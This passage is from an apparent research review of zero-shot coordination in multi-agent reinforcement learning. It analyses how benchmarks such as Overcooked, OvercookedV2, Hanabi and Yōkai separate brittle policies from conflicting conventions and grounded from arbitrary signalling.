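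Scores can drop only slightly with unfamiliar partners, even in a task with many possible conventions, because a policy can watch its partner and adapt. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. The goals can be shared out in 24 ways, and each agent can see the whole grid. Agents trained by plain self-play averaged 990 with their training partners (self-play) and 77 with agents from other runs (cross-play). Kang and colleagues then trained agents with more varied partners, which had been penalised for going near certain states and so had to find other routes. These agents averaged 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Nearly all of the original drop in score was therefore avoidable, even though the runs had settled on different conventions.

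### State augmentation in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues suspected that brittleness also explained most failures in the original Overcooked, after playing with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues offer online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could make the agents fail by leaving plates on several counters. The agents could still have made soup, but they stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

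To test the idea, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method) in ordinary self-play. They trained another ten for the same number of steps with a change to the starting states:

1. All ten agents play some episodes with each other.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these episodes in a shared buffer.
3. Each agent trains in self-play, but every episode begins in a state drawn at random from the buffer.
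4. The program empties the buffer and repeats the process, for ten iterations in all.

An agent might therefore begin an episode in a kitchen that two other agents had left half-way through a soup. It still played that episode with its own copy and never trained with another agent. Gessler and colleagues then tested all pairings within each group over 500 episodes:

| Kitchen | Standard SP | Standard XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap |
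|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, there was no gap between scores with training partners and scores with strangers. Gessler and colleagues think these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so separately trained agents rarely behave in ways their partners haven't seen. In Forced Coordination, some standard pairs averaged less than one soup, while the augmented agents lost only 8 points with strangers. Augmentation removed 87% of the gap there, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. No augmented pair failed completely in any kitchen.

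Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Their results are convincing for the Forced Coordination kitchen, but the gaps of 71 and 44 points in the other two kitchens need more explanation.

### The remaining gaps

Part of the 71-point gap between self-play and cross-play in Coordination Ring comes from some of the augmented agents finding a faster strategy that scores about 300 points. This raised the self-play average by 55 points, while cross-play rose by 102. The ten self-play scores have a mean of 269 and a standard deviation of 44, as they would if five agents scored 225 and five scored 313. If every pair of such agents did as well as its weaker member, the cross-play average would be about 245. Unequal skill would then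 account for 24 points of the gap, and brittleness or conflict for the other 47.

In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a way to judge whether the kitchen itself creates a conflict. They ask what an agent must know about its partner to play optimally. For example, a driver must know which side of the road others use, but not where they are going. Two partner policies are strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. An agent only needs to know which class of equivalent policies its partner's policy belongs to, and if there is only one class, it needs to know nothing about its partner.

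Lauffer and colleagues computed these classes exactly for several small kitchens:

- *Schelling Point.* Two cooks both need a useful central tile. There are two classes, which differ in who takes the tile first.
- *Locked In.* The cooks must put a tomato in a pot and an onion exactly one step later. If they can see each other, there are two classes, one for each way of dividing up the vegetables. If the pot blocks their view, there are six, because they must also agree on one of three times for the tomato.
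- *Coordination Ring.* The cooks must put an onion and a tomato in the same pot. There is only one class. It includes different choices of vegetable, pot and route around the central island, because each cook can watch the other and respond.

The result for Coordination Ring suggests that the kitchen requires no prior agreement, but the result rests on favourable assumptions. The task lasts only 11 steps and needs one onion and one tomato, while the benchmark lasts 400 steps and needs three onions. The calculation also covers only policies that play optimally from every state, including states reached only by mistake. Learned agents don't meet that standard, so they can fail with strangers in a kitchen where perfect players would not.

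Later training results support the same conclusion. In Coordination Ring, the state-blocking agents that Kang and colleagues trained averaged 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play, a gap of 17. Agents paired with strangers in this kitchen can therefore score higher than the augmented agents did with their own copies. In Counter Circuit, the state-blocking agents still had a gap of 78, but their cross-play average was 168, slightly more than Gessler and colleagues' standard agents scored in self-play.

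Kang and colleagues' plain PPO agents also had much larger gaps than Gessler and colleagues' agents: 246 versus 118 in Coordination Ring, 190 versus 61 in Forced Coordination, and 66 versus 2 in Cramped Room. The layouts and the basic learning method are the same, so the differences must come from how the two groups implemented and trained their agents. The SP-XP gap is therefore not a fixed measure of how much coordination a layout requires.

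### The source of the starting states

Another doubt is that the buffer's states come from the same ten agents that later meet in the test, so each agent practises in situations that its future partners create. That would break the rules for a ZSC method, but it is reasonable for a diagnosis meant to find out whether familiarity with those situations is enough.

Besides making situations familiar, a shared buffer might help the agents choose the same convention, although Gessler and colleagues argue that the agents can't form shared conventions because they never train together. If many saved states show both cooks already moving clockwise around the island, all ten agents may learn to carry on clockwise. The starting state would then work like one of Lewis's precedents.

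The same augmentation did not help in one layout of OvercookedV2, where one cook has to learn the recipe from the other. The gap was 175 without it and 183 with it. Shared starting states evidently don't align every kind of convention. They may still align directions of travel, which are easier to infer from a saved state than the meaning of a signal. A cleaner experiment would fill the buffer with states from ten agents that aren't in the test.

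The verdict on Overcooked still looks broadly right. In Gessler and colleagues' tests, two of the five kitchens produce almost no gap, and a third kitchen loses nearly all its gap after augmentation. In Coordination Ring, both the theory and the later scores suggest that strangers can do well without an agreement. Counter Circuit is the least settled case. Overcooked remains useful for testing whether agents can cope with unfamiliar behaviour, which matters when they work with people, but researchers shouldn't take success there as evidence that an algorithm resolves conflicts between conventions.

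### Tests of single situations

A score for a whole episode doesn't reveal which situations defeat an agent. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check small pieces of a program separately. They placed agents in Overcooked situations with an obvious right response and checked whether the agents found it within a time limit. The tests fall into three groups:

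- *Robustness to states.* The right response is about the same whoever the partner is. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter and the agent should deliver it.
- *Robustness to partners.* The right response depends on the partner's behaviour. For example, the partner is carrying a soup and insists on coming through, so the agent should move aside.
- *Robustness to partners, with memory.* The agent must notice a pattern over time. For example, the partner has stopped moving and the agent should take over its work.

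The first group of tests comes close to isolating brittleness, because a conflicting convention doesn't explain why an agent ignores a finished soup. None of the learned agents passed more than 65% of the tests overall. A hand-designed planning program passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

Knott and colleagues also tried varied starting states taken from recorded games between people. Their agents trained with models of human players instead of copies of themselves. The varied starts raised the scores on the unit tests, but the average reward with 20 unseen partner models stayed the same or fell, depending on the type of model in training. An agent can therefore become more robust without scoring higher on average with strangers.

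Gessler and colleagues, by contrast, found a large rise in cross-play. One likely reason is that they took their starting states from the pairings they later scored, whereas Knott and colleagues took theirs from games between people. Average scores improve most when practice covers the situations the test partners create.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

An agent that trains in one kitchen can succeed by memorising movements, such as going to the third tile from the left and pressing "interact". Knott and colleagues suggested that truly robust agents would need varied layouts as well as varied partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with ordinary self-play but changed the environment in every episode.

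The first test of cross-environment training used a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. The squares are equally far away, so "red goes up, blue goes down" works as well as the reverse. Ordinary self-play agents did badly with strangers on the single map they trained on. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, did better on that map but failed on 100 maps with other positions. Cross-environment agents, which trained on random maps that excluded the original one, scored 0.931 with strangers on the original map, where a perfect player would score 0.955.

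This is further evidence that state coverage matters. The objection to the shared buffer doesn't apply here, because the agents never saw states produced by other agents. They only needed enough varied practice with their own copies.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five original layouts and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random. The cross-environment agents trained on these generated kitchens, but not on the five exact originals. In cross-play on the originals, they still did better on average than agents that had trained on each one. On 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner, both scored zero.

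Jha and colleagues conclude that training in varied environments can help agents more with new partners than training with varied partners does. A later comparison by Kang and colleagues gives this ranking less support. In cross-play, fictitious co-play, which trains with varied partners, beat the cross-environment method by 107 to 52 in Counter Circuit and 140 to 81 in Forced Coordination. It won narrowly in Cramped Room and lost narrowly in Coordination Ring.

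In a study with 80 people, the cross-environment agents scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. But participants rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and these agents had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person with a poor plan may score lower than one that follows its own plan. A lower score with human partners can therefore mean that the agent adapted to them.

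*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) makes the change of kitchen much harder. Agents train on generated layouts, without using the walls of the test kitchens, and then face new kitchens and new partners. The researchers tried four ways of choosing training layouts, from random placement to a learned "teacher" that designs kitchens for the agent. The best combination of method and network averaged 13 points in self-play on the five original kitchens, less than the 20 points awarded for one soup. Agents with the same network averaged 217 when trained on those five kitchens. The training layouts were part of the problem, since about a quarter of the randomly generated ones were impossible to solve.

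For the 2025 journal version, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them on 32 kitchens made by rotating, mirroring and squeezing simple layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points. This is compatible with Jha and colleagues' finding that their agents can handle new arrangements of objects within familiar walls. The retest shows that this skill doesn't carry over to unfamiliar walls.

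When both the kitchen and the partner change, a low score has even more possible causes. Testing the two changes separately narrows them down:

| Partner | Likely causes of a low score in a familiar kitchen | Likely causes of a low score in a new kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Own training partner | Weak policy | Weak policy, or skills tied to the old kitchen |
| Stranger | Weak or brittle policy, or conflicting conventions | Any of these |

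The Generalisation Challenge's self-play tests show that agents fail in new kitchens even when paired with copies of themselves. An agent that averages 13 points with its own copy can lose at most 13 with a stranger, so the benchmark currently has almost no room to measure coordination. The zero scores on Jha and colleagues' 100 new kitchens have the same limitation, because agents that have learned to cook in only one layout may fail in another with any partner.

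A benchmark should still vary the task so that agents can't memorise it. But it should report how well each agent does with its own partner in every new kitchen, and designers should draw conclusions about coordination only from kitchens where those scores are high. Even there, scores may drop with strangers because the agents reach unfamiliar states, so designers also need a check such as a best response trained with varied partners.

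## What hidden information makes agents communicate through their actions?

A common way to build a task with conflicting conventions is to give one player a fact that the other needs. The players then need signals, and the meaning of most signals is arbitrary. But limiting what agents can see does not always create a need for signals. In the original Overcooked, a trained pair might score just as well with half of each cook's view blacked out.

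### Hidden facts that don't matter

Gessler and colleagues build on an argument from *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023), a revision of a StarCraft II benchmark whose original version had too little randomness. If a game always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results, the agents can play one game with the best team policy, record what each of them does, and repeat those actions in every later game without observing anything. The same actions will lead through the same states to the same reward. Such a policy is called open-loop because it depends only on the time step and on which agent is acting. If an open-loop policy reaches the maximum score, a trained team doesn't need its observations, so hiding some of them doesn't lower the score it can reach.

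A stranger doesn't know its partner's list, so it has to watch its partner. But it can only learn the partner's plan, such as which way the partner walks around the island, because the partner knows nothing about the kitchen that the stranger doesn't.

Adding randomness is not enough either, because agents can often work out a hidden fact for themselves. A cook that put the third onion in a pot can predict from the other end of the kitchen that the soup will be ready 20 steps later, or it can walk over and look. Gessler and colleagues tested self-play agents in the five original kitchens with a limited view and random starting positions. These agents scored at least as well as earlier agents that saw everything, but they also had a better network with a memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the view. Still, Gessler and colleagues concluded that these versions were not a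 hard coordination test, since most of the kitchens are small and the cooks usually share a room.

Partial observability is therefore meaningful only if an agent needs information it lacks and can get only from past observations or another agent's behaviour. In a test of communication, that information must come from the partner's behaviour.

### When one agent needs to tell another something

A short formula shows what this takes. Suppose Alice may know a fact θ about the game, and Bob chooses an action a that earns both of them r(θ, a). If Bob knows θ, it can pick the best action for each case. If not, it has to pick one action that does well on average. The difference is the value of telling Bob:

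V = average over θ of [max over a of r(θ, a)] − max over a of [average over θ of r(θ, a)]

V is zero if θ never varies, because Bob can learn it once in training. It is also zero if the same action is best for every θ. Even when V is large, Alice has nothing to communicate if Bob can also see θ. A task therefore needs randomness, asymmetric information, and an agent whose best action depends on what the other knows. In a long game, θ must also keep changing, or one successful signal will be enough for the rest of the game.

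V depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. Suppose a kitchen has two equally likely recipes and a correct soup earns 20 points. A cook that knows the recipe earns 20 points per soup, while one that guesses averages 10 if wrong soups carry no penalty, so the information is worth 10. If a wrong soup loses 20 points, guessing averages zero and the information is worth 20.

### The cat-dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a barrier hides from Bob. She can leave a light bulb off or switch it on without losing points, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5.

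The bulb is arbitrary communication. "On" can mean a cat or a dog, and only a shared convention settles which. Removing the barrier is grounded communication, because Bob sees the animal whatever Alice had in mind. (This is the puzzle behind the Button Game.) The total rewards are:

| Alice's choice | Bob is a training partner | Bob is a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with the bulb | 10 | 10 or −10, average 0 |
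| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play learn to use the bulb, which is the best choice with their training partner and the worst with a stranger. When agents from ten self-play runs were paired across runs, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

If Bob reads the bulb as Alice intends with probability q, using it earns 20q − 10 on average, which beats the 5 from removing the barrier only when q is above 0.75. More generally, if removing the barrier reduces the payoff by c, strangers should prefer it to ending the game as long as 10 − c is more than 1, so c has to be below 9. If c were zero, trained pairs would have no reason to invent a code. The game sets c to 5, well inside this range. This makes it a real test, because the reduction is large enough that self-play avoids the grounded signal, though strangers should still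 want it.

### Off-belief learning

The algorithm that Hu and colleagues designed for such cases, off-belief learning, separates how an agent explains the past from what it expects of the future. The agent interprets everything its partner has done as if it came from a fixed starting policy, π₀. It assumes that from now on everyone will follow the new policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action is then

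Q(action | history) = average, over the hidden states that are likely if π₀ produced the history, of [reward now + future reward if everyone follows π₁]

and π₁ favours the actions with the highest values.

In the cat-dog game, let π₀ act at random. The solution starts from the last move:

1. *Bob sees only the bulb.* A random Alice switches it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so the odds are still even. A guess averages 0, and Bob takes the 0.5.
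2. *Bob sees the animal.* It doesn't matter that a random Alice would have removed the barrier by accident. Bob guesses correctly.
3. *Alice chooses.* Alice expects Bob to respond in these ways. The bulb leads to 0.5, ending the game gives 1, and removing the barrier gives 5.

Alice removes the barrier, and in the experiment agents trained this way earned 5 both with their own partners and with strangers. A plain best response to a random partner does worse, because a grounded signal is only worth sending if the partner will make good use of it. If Bob picks one of its three options at random, removing the barrier earns about −4.8 and using the bulb about 0.2, so Alice ends the game. Agents trained by this kind of level-by-level reasoning also ended the game at the first level, and at higher levels they went straight to an arbitrary code for the bulb.

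Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning produces a single policy π₁ from each starting policy π₀. In self-play, a signal's meaning depends on how the partner reads it, and the partner's reading depends on what the sender means by it, so many codes can be stable. In off-belief learning, π₀ fixes every signal's meaning in advance. The last player's best action follows from those meanings, then the best action before it, and so on back to the start.

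The proof requires players to take turns. If both players move once, at the same time, they have no earlier actions to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding the first move from the second player. But the method would still miss the 0.9 lever, because the levers worth 1 have a slightly higher expected payoff with a random partner. Level-by-level reasoning misses it for the same reason. The method helps when players have grounded information to use.

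### Adding conventions one level at a time

An agent that reads nothing into its partner's choices misses a lot of information, so off-belief learning can be repeated with the level-1 policy as the new π₀. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been acting sensibly on grounded information. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. A level-3 agent interprets past actions as level-2 play, and so on.

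Hanabi is too large to solve backwards, so each level is trained with imagined situations:

1. A network learns from games played by π₀ to guess the cards in a player's own hand.
2. At each turn of a training game, the program draws a plausible hand from this network.
3. It simulates the player's action and the partner's reply with that hand, using the current version of π₁.
4. The player learns from the rewards in the simulation instead of those in the real game.

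The last step keeps private codes out. If the partner's hint secretly meant "play your first card", the real hand would bear that out, but a hand drawn on the assumption of random hints would not. Five runs per method gave these average scores, where the last column is for play with a bot trained to imitate people:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
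| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents can score almost 21 out of 25 in Hanabi without any conventions, because the rules force every hint to be true. Conventions add only about three points, but agents that have not trained together can lose nearly all their points if their conventions are incompatible. Higher levels do not raise the score with every partner. With an Other-Play agent that signals mainly through ranks, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4.

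### OvercookedV2

OvercookedV2 sets the cat-dog problem in a kitchen. Gessler and colleagues changed the original game in three ways. Each cook sees only the cells within a set distance, two cells in the main experiments. Cooks start in random positions. Most importantly, there are several ingredients, and the program picks the recipe at random. A block called the recipe indicator shows the recipe, but only nearby cooks can see it. In the layouts designed to test coordination, there are two possible recipes, each with three units of a single ingredient, and only one cook can reach the indicator.

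A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Cooks cannot send messages, but they can signal by leaving an ingredient on a counter or moving in a particular way in view of their partner. Some layouts also have a button that displays the recipe for a few steps, for a penalty. Like removing the barrier in the cat-dog game, pressing the button reveals the truth whatever the cook intends.

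Each of the three classes of layout comes in a simple and a larger version:

- *Grounded coordination.* One cook sees the recipe and the other has to prepare the dish. The informed cook can pay for the button or use a free signal. These layouts test whether agents accept the cost of a signal that any partner can understand.
- *Test-time protocol formation.* There is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They have to use this feedback to agree on a code during the episode.
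- *Demo cooking.* There is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put an ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to recognise it as a demonstration of the recipe.

Strangers could form a protocol by learning from the results of their deliveries. Suppose the informed cook puts an onion on the counter for one recipe and broccoli for the other, and the partner knows that this is a signal but not what it means. The first delivery is a guess, worth 0 points on average. Its result reveals the code, so every later soup can be right. Over ten deliveries, the strangers would average 180 points, compared with 200 for a trained pair. In practice, strangers also have to work out which of their partner's many actions are signals, but the feedback should still let them recover much of the trained pair's score. No fixed response to the signal can do this, because the right response depends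 on which code the partner uses.

The demonstration in the third class falls between arbitrary and strictly grounded. The rules allow a cook to put the wrong ingredient in the pot, so the ingredient alone doesn't prove what the recipe is. It is informative only if the cook is trying to make the right soup. It is natural to assume this of a stranger, and the assumption resembles what off-belief learning adds at level 2.

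### Scores with strangers in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods: ordinary self-play, self-play with augmented starting states, Other-Play with the two ingredients swapped at random, and Fictitious Co-Play. Each cell gives the average self-play score, followed by the cross-play score:

| Layout | Self-play | State-augmented | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
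|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

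A score of −55 is worse than two cooks would get by doing nothing. The self-play agents can still cook, but they deliver more wrong soups than right ones. In recordings of the episodes, agents use codes such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, some agents stop working and others repeatedly deliver the wrong dish.

State augmentation closes little of the gap in most of the grounded coordination layouts, as one would expect if the agents' codes conflict. The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where it raises the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and closes about 60% of the gap. Much of the difficulty in that layout therefore comes from unfamiliar situations, which makes it the weakest of the six as a test of conventions.

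Fictitious Co-Play has the highest cross-play score in all four layouts of the first two classes, but 46 points is a little over two soups' worth, while a self-play pair in the same kitchen earns nearly eight soups' worth. The gap of 22 is small mainly because the agents also do badly with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents never trained with copies of themselves and because their training population was small, with eight self-play agents saved at three stages each. Members of the population may also use opposite codes, in which case an agent that can't tell them apart does best to ignore their signals.

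Such an agent can still score above zero. Gessler and colleagues chose the penalty so that a cook who alternates between the two dishes, ignoring the partner, would average zero points. This works if the program draws a new recipe after every delivery, but they describe the recipe as changing only after a successful one. The alternating cook would then always follow a wrong delivery with a right one. In the long run, two-thirds of the deliveries would succeed, for an average of 6.7 points per delivery. Eight deliveries would earn about 50 points without any communication, close to what Fictitious Co-Play earned in Grounded Coordination Simple. We can't tell from the scores whether the agents used this trick, so the scores are not evidence that the agents understood each other.

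### Newer results

Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the grounded coordination layouts and to struggle with protocol formation, but they did not test it. The more recent scores concern the layout where strangers already did best. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports these results for Demo Cook Simple from October 2026:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
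|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Other-Play | 149 in 2025; not given for 2026 | 116.8, up from 47 in 2025 |
| Other-Play with joint attention | 143.3 | 132.2 |

Changing the format of the agents' view alone accounts for about 70 of the 85 points between the old Other-Play score and the best new one. In 2025, each agent received its local view as a patch on a map of the whole kitchen, with the rest blank. The newer experiments centre the view on the agent. With the old format, agents developed extra conventions tied to fixed places in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients doesn't remove.

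The joint-attention method also gives each agent a map of its partner's attention, limited to the area the agent can see. This is a separate channel between the agents, so the result doesn't measure communication through actions alone. The method's 15-point lead over Other-Play is also uncertain, since the standard error of the Other-Play score is 10.9. The experiments leave out the four layouts in which ordinary self-play scored below zero with unseen partners.

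Agents that adapt during play might be one answer to protocol formation. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt from its record of recent play. One trains it to imitate the progress of other agents as they learn, and the other trains it to predict an expert's action from the record. The test partners were hand-written programs in OvercookedV2 that never changed their behaviour, so only the tested agent could adapt. Both methods often scored below agents that acted at random, and they did not improve over repeated episodes.

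An agent that cooks well but misreads the recipe can score below a random cook. The random cook rarely completes a soup, so it rarely incurs the penalty for a wrong one, while the skilled agent can go far below zero. The lack of improvement is therefore stronger evidence than the below-random scores that these agents didn't learn about their partners.

### Partners out of sight

A limited view can make a task harder for unfamiliar partners even if the rules hide nothing from either player. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information hidden by the rules of a game, such as a player's own cards in Hanabi, from information that depends on where the agents are standing. In the paper's kitchen environments, a partner can walk out of view, and the agent then has to guess where the partner is and what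 it is doing.

Their agents keep a running estimate of the partner's position and likely next actions. They learn to make these estimates from the partner's recorded behaviour during training, but in the test they have only their own view. They also train with artificial partners from a model that learned from both cooks' combined views. The researchers tested the agents with twelve held-out partners in Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each agent sees an area of seven by seven cells. The new method averaged 249 in the open kitchen and 126 in the ring-shaped one, compared with 166 and 77 for the best earlier method. In the layout that forces the cooks to work together, the two methods scored about the same, averaging 25 and 24.

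To check what the estimates contributed, Yang and colleagues blanked them out in the trained agent. Its performance fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view, which is good evidence that the hidden information mattered. But this kind of hidden information rewards memory and prediction, and doesn't require the partner to convey anything. A designer who wants to test communication still needs something like the recipe indicator.

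### The Yōkai Learning Environment

The card game Yōkai combines both kinds of hidden information. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned it into a benchmark because the best methods now reach almost the same score in Hanabi with strangers as with their own partners. In the smallest version, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and two players have to group them by colour. On each turn, a player does the following:

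1. Look at two cards in private.
2. Move one card, keeping all the cards connected.
3. Turn over a hint card, or place one that is already face up on a card to suggest its colour.

A player can also end the game at the start of a turn. If the colours are grouped, each hint card still face down is worth 5 points. A hint that is face up but unplaced is worth 2, a correct one on the table is worth 1, and a wrong one subtracts 1. With four hint cards, the maximum score is 20, but a team that uses all its hints correctly scores only 4. Ending early with the cards in the wrong places scores zero or slightly below.

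Players therefore gain by learning from each other's moves. Suppose Bob knows that one card is blue. Alice looks at that card and a second one, then moves one next to the other. Bob can infer that the second card is also blue without seeing it. Both players have to keep track of such conclusions as the cards move, and decide when they jointly know enough to stop.

Hints are less reliable in Yōkai than in Hanabi. A hint card can show several colours, and players may place it on a card of a colour it doesn't show, so hints are not grounded communication.

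The table gives each method's average scores over twelve runs. The program kept showing agents the colours of all the cards they had looked at, to separate coordination from memory. The high-entropy method is ordinary self-play with an unusually large reward for varied actions.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early endings that win, self-play | Early endings that win, cross-play |
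|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High-entropy self-play | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 83% | 76% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 90% | 75% |

Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid scored 5.7 on average, which is a rough guide at best. When ordinary self-play agents play with strangers, they are wrong half the time when they decide that the cards are ready. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict the colours of the cards from each agent's internal state. The model was less accurate when the agent played with a stranger, which suggests that the agents' internal representation of the cards gets worse along with their score.

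In Hanabi, the high-entropy method does best, followed by off-belief learning and then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play comes first and off-belief learning is clearly last. The high-entropy method comes second, but its score has a standard error of 0.8, so it is too close to Other-Play to rank the two with confidence. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't explain why off-belief learning makes no progress with strangers in Yōkai, but the nature of the hints may be part of the reason. In Hanabi even a random player's hints are true, so a level-1 agent can learn from them. A random Yōkai player puts hints anywhere, so they carry no information at level 1 and the higher levels have less to build on. Off-belief learning also takes more computation in Yōkai, because each simulation has to run for eight steps instead of two before the same player acts again.

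The choice of symmetries also matters more than in Hanabi. Other-Play with only the colours shuffled scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. Rotating the table instead gave scores of 6.4 and 4.8, and shuffling the colours as well as rotating the table made no difference to cross-play. Agents evidently form conventions about where to gather the cards, much as the OvercookedV2 agents did about places in the kitchen.

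Larger versions are not yet useful for testing coordination. With sixteen cards, self-play agents score zero even with their own partners. In the three-player game, high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first move, which wins about one time in thirty. They scored 0.9 with both their own partners and strangers, but these equal scores don't show coordination because the agents ended the game immediately. Without the memory aid, Other-Play agents with the standard network also scored zero, and a network with a stronger memory raised this only to 0.3. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore recommend the nine-card game with the aid on, although this removes the part of Yōkai where players have to remember what they saw.

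## How can a designer check that a task demands what it claims to?

The rules of a task show what it hides from each player, but not whether good play depends on the hidden part. A designer can test this by taking observations or memory away from the agents and seeing whether their scores fall. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, did this in a game they had designed to require reasoning about other players, and the scores barely fell.

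### The Prediction Game

Four agents play the Prediction Game. At each step, each agent sees the last actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action, and predicts what the others are choosing. The shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent agents, whose networks carry a memory from step to step, and memoryless agents, which respond only to the current observation. They also trained blind versions of both, which observed nothing at all, not even their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with simple programs that step through the actions in a fixed cycle:

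| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind, memoryless agent gets the same input at every step, so it can predict its teammates only if they keep to particular actions. The teams had settled into doing this, and the agents that could see made little use of their observations. All four kinds of agent lost about half their score when their partners changed.

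When agents were trained from scratch with the cycling programs, recurrent agents learned to predict their partners, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Each program started at a random point in its cycle, so an agent had to watch it to predict it. An agent can predict these partners without any prior agreement, so the low scores with replaced partners came from lacking a skill the agents had never needed. Tessera and colleagues blame the benchmark's design, not the learning method.

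A high score from a blind agent proves that the task doesn't require observation. A low score is weaker evidence that it does, because a different blind agent, or the same one trained differently, might still score well.

### Six diagnostics

The same researchers then built six diagnostics for existing benchmarks, described in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). One compares scores, and the other five use mutual information to measure statistical dependence in the behaviour of trained agents. The mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z, and it is zero if X adds nothing.

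For agent i at a given step, let Oᵢ be the current observation, Aᵢ the action, Hᵢ the memory of earlier steps, and Pᵢ all its past observations and actions. The diagnostics are:

- *Memory–reactive gap* = J(recurrent) − J(memoryless). This is how much more a team scores when its agents have a memory.
- *History–action relevance* = I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ). This is how much an agent's history helps to predict its action once we know what it sees now.
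- *Observation–action relevance* = I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ). This is how well the current observation predicts the action. A high value means that the agent mostly reacts to what is in front of it.
- *Private information flow* = I(Pᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ, Oⱼ). This is how much agent i's past and current observation help to predict agent j's action, beyond everything j itself has seen and done.
- *Action–action coupling* = I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ). This is how closely two agents' actions at the same moment go together, beyond what their current observations explain.
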